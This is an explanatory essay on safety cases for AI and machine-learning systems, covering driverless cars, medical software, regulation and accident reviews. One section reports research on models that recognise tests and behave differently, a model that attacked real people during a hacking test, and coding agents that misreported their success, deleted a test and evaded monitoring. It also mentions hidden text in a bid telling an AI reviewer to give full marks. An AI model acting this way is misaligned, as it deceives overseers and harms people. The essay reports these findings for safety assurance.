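Repeating a full regulatory review for every update would be slow. For medical devices, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve some changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The plan, which the manufacturer submits with its application for the device, describes the intended changes, how they will be made and tested, and their likely benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan.

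For the clinic's risk predictor, a plan might allow retraining every six months on new records of the same kind. It could require the new version to miss no more than 5% of seriously ill patients, overall and in each main patient group, on data the developers had not used before. If a version failed, the manufacturer could not release it under the plan. Extending the predictor from adults to children would normally need a separate application because it changes the intended use. The plan also cannot cover a change that nobody foresaw, and its tests may miss hazards that the hazard analysis missed.

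### The cars that passed stopped school buses

A software update in 2025 caused some of Waymo's driverless taxis to pass school buses that had stopped for children. The cars already had a feature that moved them out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses. According to the *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that Waymo submitted to NHTSA, a release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted the behaviour of other road users. This change made the existing feature dangerous, because a car that was stopping for a school bus could then calculate that it was blocking the bus, and drive on.

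Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September. Its engineers found the cause in October while analysing a rise in such cases, and Waymo updated all the affected cars between 5 and 17 November. In December it issued a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. Waymo reported no collisions from the fault, so an indicator based on crashes would have given no warning.

People outside the company also found cases. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) records that a media report from Atlanta prompted the regulator to open an investigation on 17 October. The Atlanta case also led the school district in Austin, Texas, to review footage from its bus cameras. According to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*, no bus driver had reported the violations.

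Published counts differ because they cover different dates, places and sets of incidents. The recall report lists 12 citations that Waymo linked to the fault, all from before the update was complete. Austin's schools had documented 19 incidents when Topka, who directs NHTSA's defect investigations, wrote to Waymo about them. By mid-January 2026 the schools had confirmed 24, according to School Transportation News. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) still gives the earlier figure of 19 for Austin and adds six in Atlanta.

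In December, Waymo said the update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, and it declined to suspend service near schools (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025). It also told The Independent that its cars have a low rate of crashes that injure pedestrians. That record supports a claim about crashes, but it doesn't show that the cars stop properly for school buses. The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that Waymo also collected data on Austin's school buses in December, apparently to help its cars recognise the buses' signals.

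The violations continued, and at least one had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of an incident in Austin on 12 January. The car stopped for the bus and sent a remote worker a question about whether the bus's signals were active. The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. Fully correcting the original software fault would not have prevented the car's violation, because the car also depended on the worker's answer.

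In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new investigation of 2,895 vehicles to determine whether the recall had worked. NHTSA gives no total for the incidents it has identified, but says most occurred after the update was complete. Waymo says it has received no school bus citations since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*).

This is encouraging, but citations are an incomplete measure. The first known case did not lead to a citation, and the cars meet fewer school buses when schools close for the summer. A better indicator would count how often the cars meet a stopped school bus and how often they wait until its signals are off. By the 3/*n* rule, 600 independent encounters without a violation would show with 95% confidence that the cars fail in fewer than 1 in 200 encounters.

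## What changes when the component is a large general-purpose model?

Developers trained the sign detector and the clinic's risk predictor for one job each. A large general-purpose model, such as the language model behind a chatbot, can attempt almost any task described in words. One company, the supplier, trains the model, and another, the builder, fits it into a product by writing instructions for it, giving it documents to read and connecting it to other software. The builder has to write the product's safety case, but using such a model weakens five assumptions behind the usual argument.

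| Assumption | Sign detector | General-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| The inputs have limits. | Camera images of roads in stated conditions | Anything a user can write or attach |
| Each input has one correct answer. | A stop sign is there or it is not. | Many different summaries of a document may be acceptable. |
| The team knows the training data. | The developers chose and labelled the images. | The supplier used a vast collection that the builder cannot inspect. |
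| The version stays fixed. | The developers decide when to retrain. | The supplier may change the model without notice. |
| One developer controls the model and the system. | The car maker can have the detector retrained. | The builder controls only what surrounds the model. |

The builder cannot write the AMLAS arguments about data and learning, because only the supplier knows what happened at those stages. Verification therefore matters more, but it is also harder, because the training data may have included published tests. The builder needs test cases that have never been public.

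*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* describes two further difficulties. Suppliers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it, so the hazard analysis has to consider what the model could do beyond its assigned task. The model's behaviour also depends heavily on the instructions, documents and tools around it. A builder who rewrites the instructions has in effect changed the component and needs to test it again.

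### A car that takes instructions

Vision-language-action (VLA) models combine camera images with written or spoken language and produce driving actions. SimLingo, a research VLA model, drives in the CARLA simulator and can explain its decisions in words. In *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026) use SimLingo to develop argument patterns for cars that take instructions from their passengers.

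The new hazard is that the car may follow an unsafe instruction. A passenger might ask it to reverse while a pedestrian is behind it, or to overtake when there is no room. Developers can't simply give the car a list of forbidden instructions, because whether an instruction is safe depends on the situation.

Yu and colleagues start from a standard automotive hazard analysis, which rates how severe, likely and controllable each danger is. They consider nine driving situations, including intersections, lane changes, overtaking and reversing. They also add "safe events", which describe what should happen when the car follows a safe instruction. The resulting argument has these levels:

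| Level | Content |
|---|---|
| Top goal | SimLingo is sufficiently safe to use. |
| Context | It drives in the CARLA simulator with a camera as its sensor, among vehicles and pedestrians that behave randomly. |
| Main goals | It processes camera information properly, rejects dangerous instructions and accepts safe ones. |
| Lower goals | It handles instructions correctly in each driving situation. |
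| Evidence | Material from the system's documents and outputs |

The goals of rejecting unsafe instructions and accepting safe ones have separate patterns, and a safety case needs both. A car that refused every instruction would never obey a dangerous one, but it would be useless and sometimes dangerous. For example, a passenger may shout "stop" after seeing a child whom the camera has missed. Yu and colleagues want the car to accept safe instructions mainly so that it reaches its destination without too many penalty points in the simulator. They gave safe events no risk ratings, so their analysis does not show how much harm a wrongly refused instruction could do.

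The paper provides a structure for the argument, but it does not measure how often SimLingo makes the right choice. By the 3/*n* rule, testers would need 3,000 independent dangerous instructions, all correctly refused, to show with 95% confidence that the car obeys fewer than one in 1,000. To show this separately for each of the nine situations, they would need 27,000. Even those tests would not cover a passenger who keeps rewording a request until the car obeys. Yu and colleagues leave ambiguous instructions, deliberately misleading instructions and conflicts between different kinds of input to future work. The paper also lacks evidence from real roads, where pedestrians do not behave randomly.

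### When nobody knows the right answer

A tester can decide whether reversing towards a pedestrian is dangerous, but some tasks have no agreed answer to test against. For these, *A Structured Approach* provides a pattern for arguing that a new process is no worse than the one it replaces, and applies it to the government tender system mentioned earlier.

Under the old process, two people scored each bid independently and settled their differences by discussion or with a third person's help. The pilot replaced one of them with GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI. The team chose not to train it on past scores, because a model that copied earlier reviewers would agree with people for the wrong reason. It received the bid and the scoring criteria each time. Human pairs and mixed pairs then scored 200 synthetic tenders. The inconsistency rates given earlier, 3.0% for the human pairs and 2.8%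 for the mixed pairs, were below the 5% limit the team had set in advance. The paper concludes that the government can safely adopt the new process.

The sample is too small for that conclusion if each tender counts as one result. Six inconsistent results in 200 would be compatible with a true rate of about 1% to 6%. The difference between the two processes is even less certain. If the two sets of results were independent, the mixed pairs could plausibly be three percentage points worse than the human pairs.

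The 5% limit also does not match the claim. The paper defines the test quantity as the difference between the two rates, which is −0.2 percentage points, but then compares the 2.8% rate itself with the limit. A mixed pair that was inconsistent in 4.9% of cases would pass, although its rate would be over 60% higher than the human one. If the limit applied to the difference instead, a rate of almost 8% would pass.

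The main problem is that reviewers with the same bias can agree, and a larger sample would not solve it. Suppose 20 of the 200 bids are good bids from small firms, and human reviewers habitually mark such bids down. On the other 180 bids, any two reviewers disagree 3% of the time.

| AI reviewer | Disagreement on the 20 bids | Overall inconsistency | Result against the 5% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
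| Marks small firms down too | None | About 3% | Pass |
| Scores small firms fairly | All 20 | About 13% | Fail |

The test would accept the biased reviewer and reject the fair one. GPT-4o was not trained on past tenders, but it was trained on a great deal of human writing, so it could reproduce some of the reviewers' prejudices. Disagreement is also useful in this process because it leads somebody to recheck the bid.

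Synthetic tenders may also be easier to score than real ones. The team prepared them from past scoring rules, so they may fit those rules unusually well. Real bids can be incomplete or badly organised, and a dishonest bidder could hide text in a document telling the AI reviewer to give the bid full marks. The reviewers in the trial worked independently, but the system is meant to give the remaining human reviewer its assessments and reasons. A person who reads those first may go along with them, which would raise agreement without making the scores more accurate.

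The team could directly test the parts of the task that have right answers. It could plant faults in bids, such as a missing insurance certificate, and count how many each kind of pair finds. It could also submit the same bid under the names of a large and a small firm and compare the scores. For now, the results support only the claim that GPT-4o disagreed with a person about as often as another person did on 200 synthetic tenders.

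### Arguing from a supplier's report

Suppliers publish reports on their models, often called system cards, and a builder will want to use them as evidence. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists three kinds of evidence the company collects about whether its models behave as intended, and explains where each falls short: fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits that try to provoke bad behaviour. The amount of outside testing varies. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), some testers get far less time than they used to for studying models before release.

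A builder can sort the claims in its own case by whether the supplier's report is enough, whether the product needs new tests, or whether the builder should make the model's behaviour matter less. For the tender system, the result might look like this:

| Claim | Approach | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The model has known weaknesses, and the design allows for them. | Reuse | The supplier's report on this exact version |
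| The model applies this department's scoring rules correctly. | Test again | Bids with planted faults |
| Equal bids get equal scores, whoever submits them. | Test again | Identical bids under different names |
| Hidden text in a bid does not raise its score. | Test again and contain | Attempted attacks, and software that removes invisible text |
| The model cannot pass one bidder's prices to another. | Contain | It sees one bid at a time and has no network access. |
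| Every score is within range and the totals are correct. | Contain | Ordinary software that checks each result |

Failures in a supplier's report are easier to reuse as evidence than successes. If the supplier found that the model sometimes invents quotations, the builder should assume that it will also invent them when working with bids, and should have software check that every quoted passage appears in the document. But a finding that the model rarely invented quotations from short news articles does not show how often it would invent them from a 300-page bid. Boeing made a similar mistake with the 737 MAX when it relied on the subsystem's record in a different aircraft.

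Containment can support a stronger argument than testing, because the builder does not have to estimate how often the model would try something harmful. The builder can assume the worst case, as Kläs and colleagues do for out-of-scope use, and argue that the model has no means of causing harm. That argument relies on access controls and ordinary programs, which engineers can inspect. But it cannot cover mistakes in the model's own job. A plausible but wrong score is a permitted output, so only testing and human review can keep such errors rare.

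The builder also has to know when the model changes. The contract could require the supplier to keep a version fixed for a stated period and give notice before withdrawing it. Software that tracks evidence, like the framework Zhao proposes, could then list the claims that need new tests. *A Structured Approach* includes an example argument that a new version is safe because it matches its predecessors on safety benchmarks. That argument would be weak for the tender system, because the new version could do as well on every benchmark and still apply the department's rules differently.

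### Does behaviour in a test predict behaviour in use?

Large models often detect that they are being tested and occasionally change their behaviour in response, as Hsu and Arnesen note in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (2026). This is an undercutting defeater for any claim that relies on test results, because a model that behaves well in a test might behave differently in use.

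I. J. Good's measure shows how much a test result can weaken as evidence if the model may recognise the test. Suppose a well-behaved model passes a test 99% of the time, while a badly behaved one passes 20% of the time if it does not recognise the test and 99% if it does. If the badly behaved model never recognises the test, a pass is about five times as likely from the good model as from the bad one. If it recognises the test 90% of the time, the ratio falls to about 1.1, so a pass is almost no evidence of good behaviour. More tests help only if the model fails to recognise some of them.

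Models can also do worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Hsu and Arnesen found this for all six models they studied, comparing how each handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the test's purpose changed the results substantially, with correct and incorrect descriptions moving them in opposite directions. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often stated the wrong purpose. A builder therefore cannot correct for the problem by subtracting a fixed amount from every test score.

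A builder needs the supplier to estimate how much a model's behaviour changes when it suspects it is being tested. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) criticises Anthropic's report on its Claude Mythos 5.2 model for giving little or no such estimate, although the report measures how often the model shows this awareness.

Bad behaviour in a test should count against a model even if the model appeared to think that nothing was real. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) studied an incident in which an earlier Anthropic model, during a test of its hacking skills, tried to attack real people who were not involved in the test. In repeated simulations of the incident, the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations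 where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

Records of real use avoid much of this problem. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) examined 8,600 real sessions in which AI agents wrote software. In about 2% of them, an agent seriously misrepresented its success, and severe attempts to evade monitoring were about as common. One agent reported that it had converted a set of tests, but it had deleted one it could not convert. A simple program that counted the tests before and after would have caught this without relying on the agent's report.

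Such records exist only once a system is in use, but a builder can get similar evidence earlier. The tender system could score real bids for several months while two people continued to make the decisions. The team could mix in test bids that contain planted faults but look just like the real ones. This would make the test more like actual use and make any remaining difference easier to measure.

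### A case for a use and a case about a model

Some suppliers now include safety cases in their own plans for managing risk. These usually concern whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, for example by helping somebody to make a chemical weapon. The supplier may argue that the model lacks the ability, or that safeguards prevent people from using it. Such a case supports different conclusions from a builder's case:

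| | Builder's case for a defined use | Supplier's case about dangerous capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Example claim | The tender system is at least as fair as two human reviewers. | The model cannot give significant help with making a chemical weapon. |
| Scope | One department, with stated procedures | Everyone with access to the model, for any purpose |
| Main evidence | Tests inside the product and records of its use | Attempts to draw out the dangerous ability or defeat the safeguards |
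| What it does not show | That the model is safe in other products | That the model scores bids correctly |

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) draw on traditional safety engineering to criticise the kind of safety case suppliers write. (Habli also co-wrote the BIG argument.) They object that it mostly justifies a release by showing that testers found no problem shortly beforehand. They argue that an aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, not simply because it did not crash in tests. A traditional safety case covers a system's whole life, from early design to retirement.

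Their alternative addresses two dangers, that a model could help with weapons and that it could only appear to share its developers' aims. The argument for each is that controls are sufficient during development, at release and afterwards. For weapons, the evidence could include removing dangerous material from the training data, training the model to refuse requests, checking who may use it and monitoring its output. This gives a reviewer more to examine than test results alone. However, the example has placeholders such as "X%" instead of results, so it does not show that the evidence would be strong enough.

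It also leaves a blank for the operating context, which a supplier might fill with "deployed publicly". That sets almost no limits, but a traditional safety case needs limits to establish which hazards to consider and which tests are representative. The builder of the tender system can set such limits, but the builder's case then relies on the product staying within them. If the builder later gives the model internet access to look up bidders, the case must also cover the hazard of an attack on somebody else's computers.

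## Where are safety cases required, and do they make systems safer?

The department that buys the tender system can decide whether to ask for a safety case. Makers of driverless cars have less choice, and suppliers of software to English hospitals already have to write one. The table shows the requirements as of early December 2026.

| Where | Rule | Status | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries that recognise one another's vehicle approvals, including EU members and Japan | Draft UN Regulation No. 185 | Not yet in force | A safety case |
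| A wider group, including the US and China | UN Global Technical Regulation | Adopted, but only a template for national law | A safety case |
| European Union | Regulation 2022/1426 | Law | A safety management system and tests |
| China | National standard for automated driving | Planned for July 2027 | A safety case approach, according to one leading engineer |
| Britain | Statement of Safety Principles | Draft | Evidence requirements not settled |
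| US federal government | Behaviour tests for driverless cars | Planned | Tests |
| California | Deployment permit | Law | A description of a safety case |
| English health service | DCB0129 and DCB0160 | Mandatory | A clinical safety case |
| European aviation | Guidance on machine learning | Guidance | Something close to a safety case |
| Any country | UL 4600 and ISO/PAS 8800 | Voluntary | A safety case or assurance argument |

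### The United Nations rules

In June 2026 a UN forum approved two sets of rules for automated driving. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that they share a technical basis but differ in legal force. The UN Regulation binds the countries that apply it, and a vehicle approved in one of them can be sold in the others. The Global Technical Regulation has no effect until a country writes it into its own law.

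The binding UN Regulation on driverless vehicles cannot enter into force before the end of January 2027. An official notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object, and the Regulation fails if more than a fifth of them do. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that the new rules were expected to take effect in about a month, which is too early for the Regulation.

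Both texts cover cars that do all the driving within stated operating conditions, even if a person must take over when those conditions end. The manufacturer must show that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. It does this with a safety case and a safety management system, which sets out how the company handles risk. After release, the manufacturer must monitor the cars and report significant safety events.

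A co-chair of the drafting group told the forum that the rules rely more on these elements than on strict tests with pass marks, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Much therefore depends on the reviewer, so two authorities could reach different conclusions about the same case. The guidance meant to prevent this was still a draft when GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) appeared, and a restructured version was due in September. Because countries recognise one another's approvals, a weak review in one country affects roads in all the others.

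### National rules for driverless cars

The EU approves fully automated vehicles under a 2022 regulation, which limits most types to 1,500 registrations each per year. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) made it possible to approve unlimited numbers of cars that park themselves at up to 30 kilometres an hour, and added a list of test scenarios.

One of those tests shows why a list of scenarios still needs a supporting argument. The car must stop for the "smallest relevant object", which the manufacturer specifies and the regulation defines as the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to. If the system could not detect a crawling child, the manufacturer could name a standing child instead, and the car could pass. A separate clause requires the car to avoid every road user in its path, and the authority can demand extra tests, but these safeguards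 help only if someone notices the gap.

China helped to draft the UN template and is preparing its own mandatory standard. According to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026), the standard adds detail for systems that need a driver ready to take over and for systems that do not. 王 (2026) reported in *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet* that by late June the standard had been drafted and was going through approval. In an interview for 新浪汽车's *中国工程院院士李骏：自动驾驶安全进入Safety Case时代* (2026), the engineer Li Jun of Tsinghua University said that China plans to apply the requirements from July 2027. Li expects companies to have to explain why a car is safe within its operating conditions, what data support that, what the argument assumes and what risk remains, but the final text could require less.

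Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 holds automated vehicles to the standard of a careful and competent human driver and leaves the detail to a Statement of Safety Principles. The draft statement covers matters such as traffic rules, hazards and vulnerable road users. In its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026), the industry body ITS UK supports the draft but asks for clear definitions, objective metrics and practical evidence requirements. Until the government supplies these, developers won't know how much evidence they need to show that they meet the standard.

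The US has no federal safety rule in force specifically for automated driving. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) asked for public comment on the UN template, including its requirement for "a valid Safety Case". But the agency itself appears to be planning rules based on tests. Its head, Jonathan Morrison, wants objective standards so that a manufacturer "can know with certainty" whether a vehicle complies, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). Officials hope to finish the rules before President Trump's term ends.

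Fixed tests are easier to enforce than arguments, and they can catch real faults. Testing every software release with a stopped school bus might have caught the 2025 update that led Waymo's cars to drive past such buses. But like the old British checklists, tests cover only the dangers somebody has already thought of. A safety case can include both the tests and an argument for why they are sufficient.

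California requires both testing and a safety case for autonomous vehicles. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a manufacturer must test first with a safety driver and then without one, for 50,000 miles in each phase, or 500,000 for heavy trucks. The legal text, California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, also requires a "comprehensive description of a safety case", which must cover the evidence on five subjects, including "artificial intelligence safety". To change the conditions of its permit, a manufacturer has to submit an updated case and, for most vehicles, test for another 25,000 miles.

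At the human rate in Waymo's comparison, 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, ordinary drivers would complete 50,000 miles without an injury crash about 83% of the time. A clean record over that distance hardly distinguishes a safe car from one several times as dangerous, so most of the evidence for safety has to come from the safety case.

### Voluntary standards, hospitals and aircraft

UL 4600 requires a complete safety case and lists the topics it must cover, but it sets no pass/fail criteria for the product. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, gives guidance on AI in road vehicles, including the assurance argument. It supplements two older standards: ISO 26262, on faults in electrical and electronic systems, and ISO 21448, on hazards that arise when nothing has broken.

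Voluntary standards are not legally binding on their own, but a law can make them harder to ignore. California requires each subject in the safety case to follow "relevant standards and best practices" without naming any. A manufacturer that departs from UL 4600 or ISO/PAS 8800 in California will probably have to explain why.

A team that follows only ISO 26262 might also omit a component with a known hazard from its safety case. Under that standard, hazards with low enough ratings are labelled QM, for "quality management", and bring no special safety requirements. For example, the component from Abbaspour and colleagues decides whether the driver may let go of the steering wheel. If it decides wrongly, the driver may let go on a road that needs steering. This hazard rates only QM, partly because the driver remains responsible, but their analysis under ISO 21448 finds that it needs a further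 assessment of the remaining risk.

Health software in England must meet two standards. DCB0129 covers the manufacturer, and DCB0160 covers the organisation that puts the product into use. The manufacturer and the organisation must each keep a hazard log, write a clinical safety case and appoint a clinician to take responsibility for it. The clinic's risk predictor would therefore need one case about the product and another about how staff use it. Neither standard was written for learned components, so the people writing the cases must decide what evidence to give about the training data. AMLAS could help them with that.

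In aviation, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency published guidance in 2024 on machine learning that assists people or works alongside them. The guidance sets objectives for the operating conditions, the data, the learning process, verification and human factors. An applicant shows how the system meets each objective. This includes much of what AMLAS covers, but the agency does not ask for the result as a GSN argument.

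### Who reviews the case?

Under the binding UN Regulation, a national approval authority reviews the safety case. California's motor vehicle department may consult outside experts. UL 4600 calls for an independent assessment, but a company that adopts the standard voluntarily usually chooses and pays the assessor. In English hospitals, the responsible clinician generally works for the organisation that wrote the case, and no regulator has to approve it before use.

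Outsiders often see none of this, as a dispute over Tesla showed in 2026. In April the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving and then promoted it across the EU. Despite its name, the system needs an attentive driver, so it counts as driver assistance and falls outside the new UN rules. The dispute was therefore about an approval and its evidence, not a safety case under those rules.

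RDW, which judged the system safe, told Reuters that it had done "extensive testing" on closed tracks and public roads but would not say how it measured performance or safety, according to Kirkham and Mannes (2026), in *Pressured by Tesla, European Regulators Keep ‘Full Self-Driving’ Safety Data Secret*. Emails Reuters obtained show that Tesla had pressed for secrecy since late 2024. RDW says it decided on its own to protect Tesla's trade secrets. Regulators in six other European countries, including Germany, Denmark and Norway, also refuse to release the test data, according to IT之家's *特斯拉施压，欧洲监管机构对FSD安全测评数据保密* (2026).

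The secrecy matters more because researchers distrust the figures that Tesla itself supplied. Gore-Langton (2026), in *Minister won’t review Tesla self-driving cars despite concerns*, reports that ten of the 11 traffic safety researchers whom Reuters consulted criticised them. IT之家 describes two of the problems:

- **Different crashes.** Tesla compared its own crashes in which an airbag deployed with a national rate that included minor crashes. If airbags deployed in one crash in five, a car exactly as dangerous as the average would look five times safer.
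- **Different cars.** The average American car is more than 12 years old, and newer cars are safer whether or not software is driving them.

NL Times' *Dutch regulator rejects claims Tesla misled regulators on self-driving safety data* (2026) reports that RDW denies Tesla supplied misleading data and says it did not rely on the company's statistics. The Dutch infrastructure minister refused to reopen the approval. RDW's tests may well have been thorough, but nobody outside the regulator can check. Frank Mutze of the campaign group European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) said that the public can only trust that RDW did the necessary work. In April, ETSC had objected in *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026) that an EU committee meeting "behind closed doors" could extend a single national approval to the whole continent.

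RDW could publish the number of miles it tested, the conditions, its definition of a failure and its pass marks without revealing the design of Tesla's software, which is worth keeping secret. Waymo already publishes its crash rates. Oliver Carsten, a professor of transport safety at the University of Leeds, thinks RDW should release its test procedures and results.

The public learned much more about Cruise, General Motors' driverless taxi company, but only after an accident. In October 2023 a car struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and published their reports in January 2024.

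Exponent found that the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact. Pulling over is usually sensible after a side impact, but not with a person under the car. A safety case for the taxi would have needed a claim that it could tell these situations apart. Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise's staff had not told regulators plainly about the dragging and had relied on a video to show it, but connection problems interfered with the playback. Cruise chose and paid both firms, so they were not fully independent, but their reports were critical and detailed enough for an outsider to see which assumptions had failed.

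### The Nimrod safety case

A safety case can also fail after experts have reviewed it. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably escaped and reached a pipe carrying very hot air.

BAE Systems wrote the Nimrod aircraft's safety case for the Ministry of Defence between 2001 and 2005, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave examined it in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) and found it "riddled with errors". BAE had left 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified", but gave the ministry the impression that the work was complete. QinetiQ did not properly check the work, and the ministry's team did not supervise it adequately.

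Haddon-Cave traced much of this to an assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years. The people involved therefore treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm what they already believed. A team could make the same mistake with a sign detector used in cars that have driven many miles without an accident.

Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter, having people who know the aircraft write them, and calling them "risk cases" to keep attention on the dangers. He concluded that a careful one would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. His conclusion is plausible, because the engineers could have found the fuel and the hot pipe. But he knew where the fire had started, while they had to find that danger among many others.

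### Does arguing for safety make people overlook danger?

Nancy Leveson, the engineer who developed STAMP, argues in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that setting out to show a system is safe encourages confirmation bias. Even honest, competent engineers will read ambiguous evidence in the system's favour. She would have them look for ways the system could be dangerous instead, as hazard analysis already does.

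Suppose the sign detector misses several signs at dusk during a trial. An engineer writing an argument for safety may blame a dirty lens and move on, whereas one looking for dangers has a reason to test again at dusk with a clean lens.

Defenders of safety cases reply that a reviewer is supposed to challenge the argument, and that developers do some of this themselves when they record defeaters (reasons the argument might be wrong). An explicit argument also shows the reviewer why the developers thought their tests were enough, which the reviewer would have to guess from test reports and a signature alone. The bias is not unique to safety cases, since a company that wants approval has the same motive to read its results favourably when it fills in a checklist.

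The reply is convincing only if the reviewer has enough time, skill and independence. The Nimrod nominally had an independent adviser. Reviewing a learned component also requires knowledge of statistics and machine learning, and a vehicle authority may have to hire people who have it. If the safety case stays secret, other experts can't find what the official reviewer missed.

Researchers could test both Leveson's objection and the reply, since both are claims about how people behave. Leveson complained in 2011 that most papers on safety cases offered opinions or advice on writing them, but no data on whether they work.

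### What researchers have measured

For *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (2006), Greenwell, Knight and colleagues examined three published safety arguments, two about European air traffic and one about a Swiss store for nuclear waste, and found fallacies in all three. Faulty reasoning can therefore survive into finished safety cases, but three examples cannot show how common it is. A fallacy also does not mean that the system is dangerous, because a bad argument can have a true conclusion.

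Cheng, Goodrum and colleagues interviewed nine practitioners and safety experts for *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018). The interviewees generally found safety cases helpful for communication between specialists and for managing safety problems, but complained of poor tools, a poor fit with the rest of their work and a shortage of experienced staff. For *Evidence Management for Compliance of Critical Systems with Safety Standards* (2015), Nair, de la Vara and colleagues surveyed 52 practitioners from 15 countries about how they handle safety evidence. The practitioners mostly checked by hand whether the evidence was complete, and often judged it with checklists and expert opinion.

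Diemert, Shortt and Weber interviewed 19 practitioners about how they decide whether to believe a case (*How Do Practitioners Gain Confidence in Assurance Cases?*, 2025). The most common methods were review by colleagues, searching for defeaters (reasons the argument might fail) and comparison with checklists. So at least some practitioners attack their own arguments, as the reply to Leveson requires, but the interviews cannot show how many faults these practitioners find.

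People who write safety cases for a living may also overrate them, and those who agree to an interview may be unusually interested in the subject. A favourable opinion is evidence that the work feels useful, but the people who wrote the Nimrod safety case might also have said their work was useful before the aircraft crashed in 2006.

Literature reviews have not settled whether safety cases make systems safer. Nair and colleagues earlier reviewed 218 publications on safety evidence and called for more studies in industry. *Understanding What It Means for Assurance Cases to "Work"* (2017), written for NASA by Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill, drew on more than 50 sources and interviews with nearly a dozen practitioners. It sorted the supposed benefits of assurance cases into seven groups and set out the evidence for and against each. Much of that evidence came from experience rather than controlled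 comparisons.

Experiments on reviewers would test the dispute most directly, but they are rare. Researchers could plant the same faults in two versions of a file, one with a structured argument and one with only the test reports, and give each to half of the reviewers. They could also tell some reviewers to check that the system is safe and others to show that it is unsafe. If Leveson is right, the reviewers trying to show that it is unsafe should find more of the planted faults. These experiments would measure only how well people review, not whether developers build safer systems as a result.

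The worked cases for learned components suggest that writing a safety case could help a team understand its system's weaknesses, since the wildfire and prostate cancer teams both learned something new about theirs. But they might have learned the same things by testing on foreign images or studying hospital procedures without writing a safety case, and neither project had a comparison team that did this.

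### Why accident figures do not settle it

It is hard to tell from accident rates whether requiring safety cases makes an industry safer, because governments usually change several things at once. After the Piper Alpha fire, the safety case was only one of Lord Cullen's 106 recommendations. Companies also replaced equipment and trained staff, and people in the industry remembered the fire, so nobody could say how much of any later fall in accidents was due to safety cases.

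Severe accidents are also too rare for a quick comparison. Suppose a type of plant has one major accident per 1,000 years of operation, and safety cases halve that rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance, researchers would need about 47,000 years of operation with safety cases and as many without. With 300 plants in each group, that would take more than 150 years.

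The effect of safety cases should be easier to measure in road vehicles, because fleets drive millions of miles a week and injury crashes are common enough to count. Countries will adopt the UN rules at different times, and the rules require manufacturers to report on their cars in use. Researchers could compare similar fleets before and after a safety case became compulsory, as long as the crash definitions and the roads were the same. They would also have to allow for rapid improvements in the software, which would reduce crashes under any rules. To learn whether the quality of a safety case affects safety, they would need regulators' permission to read the cases.
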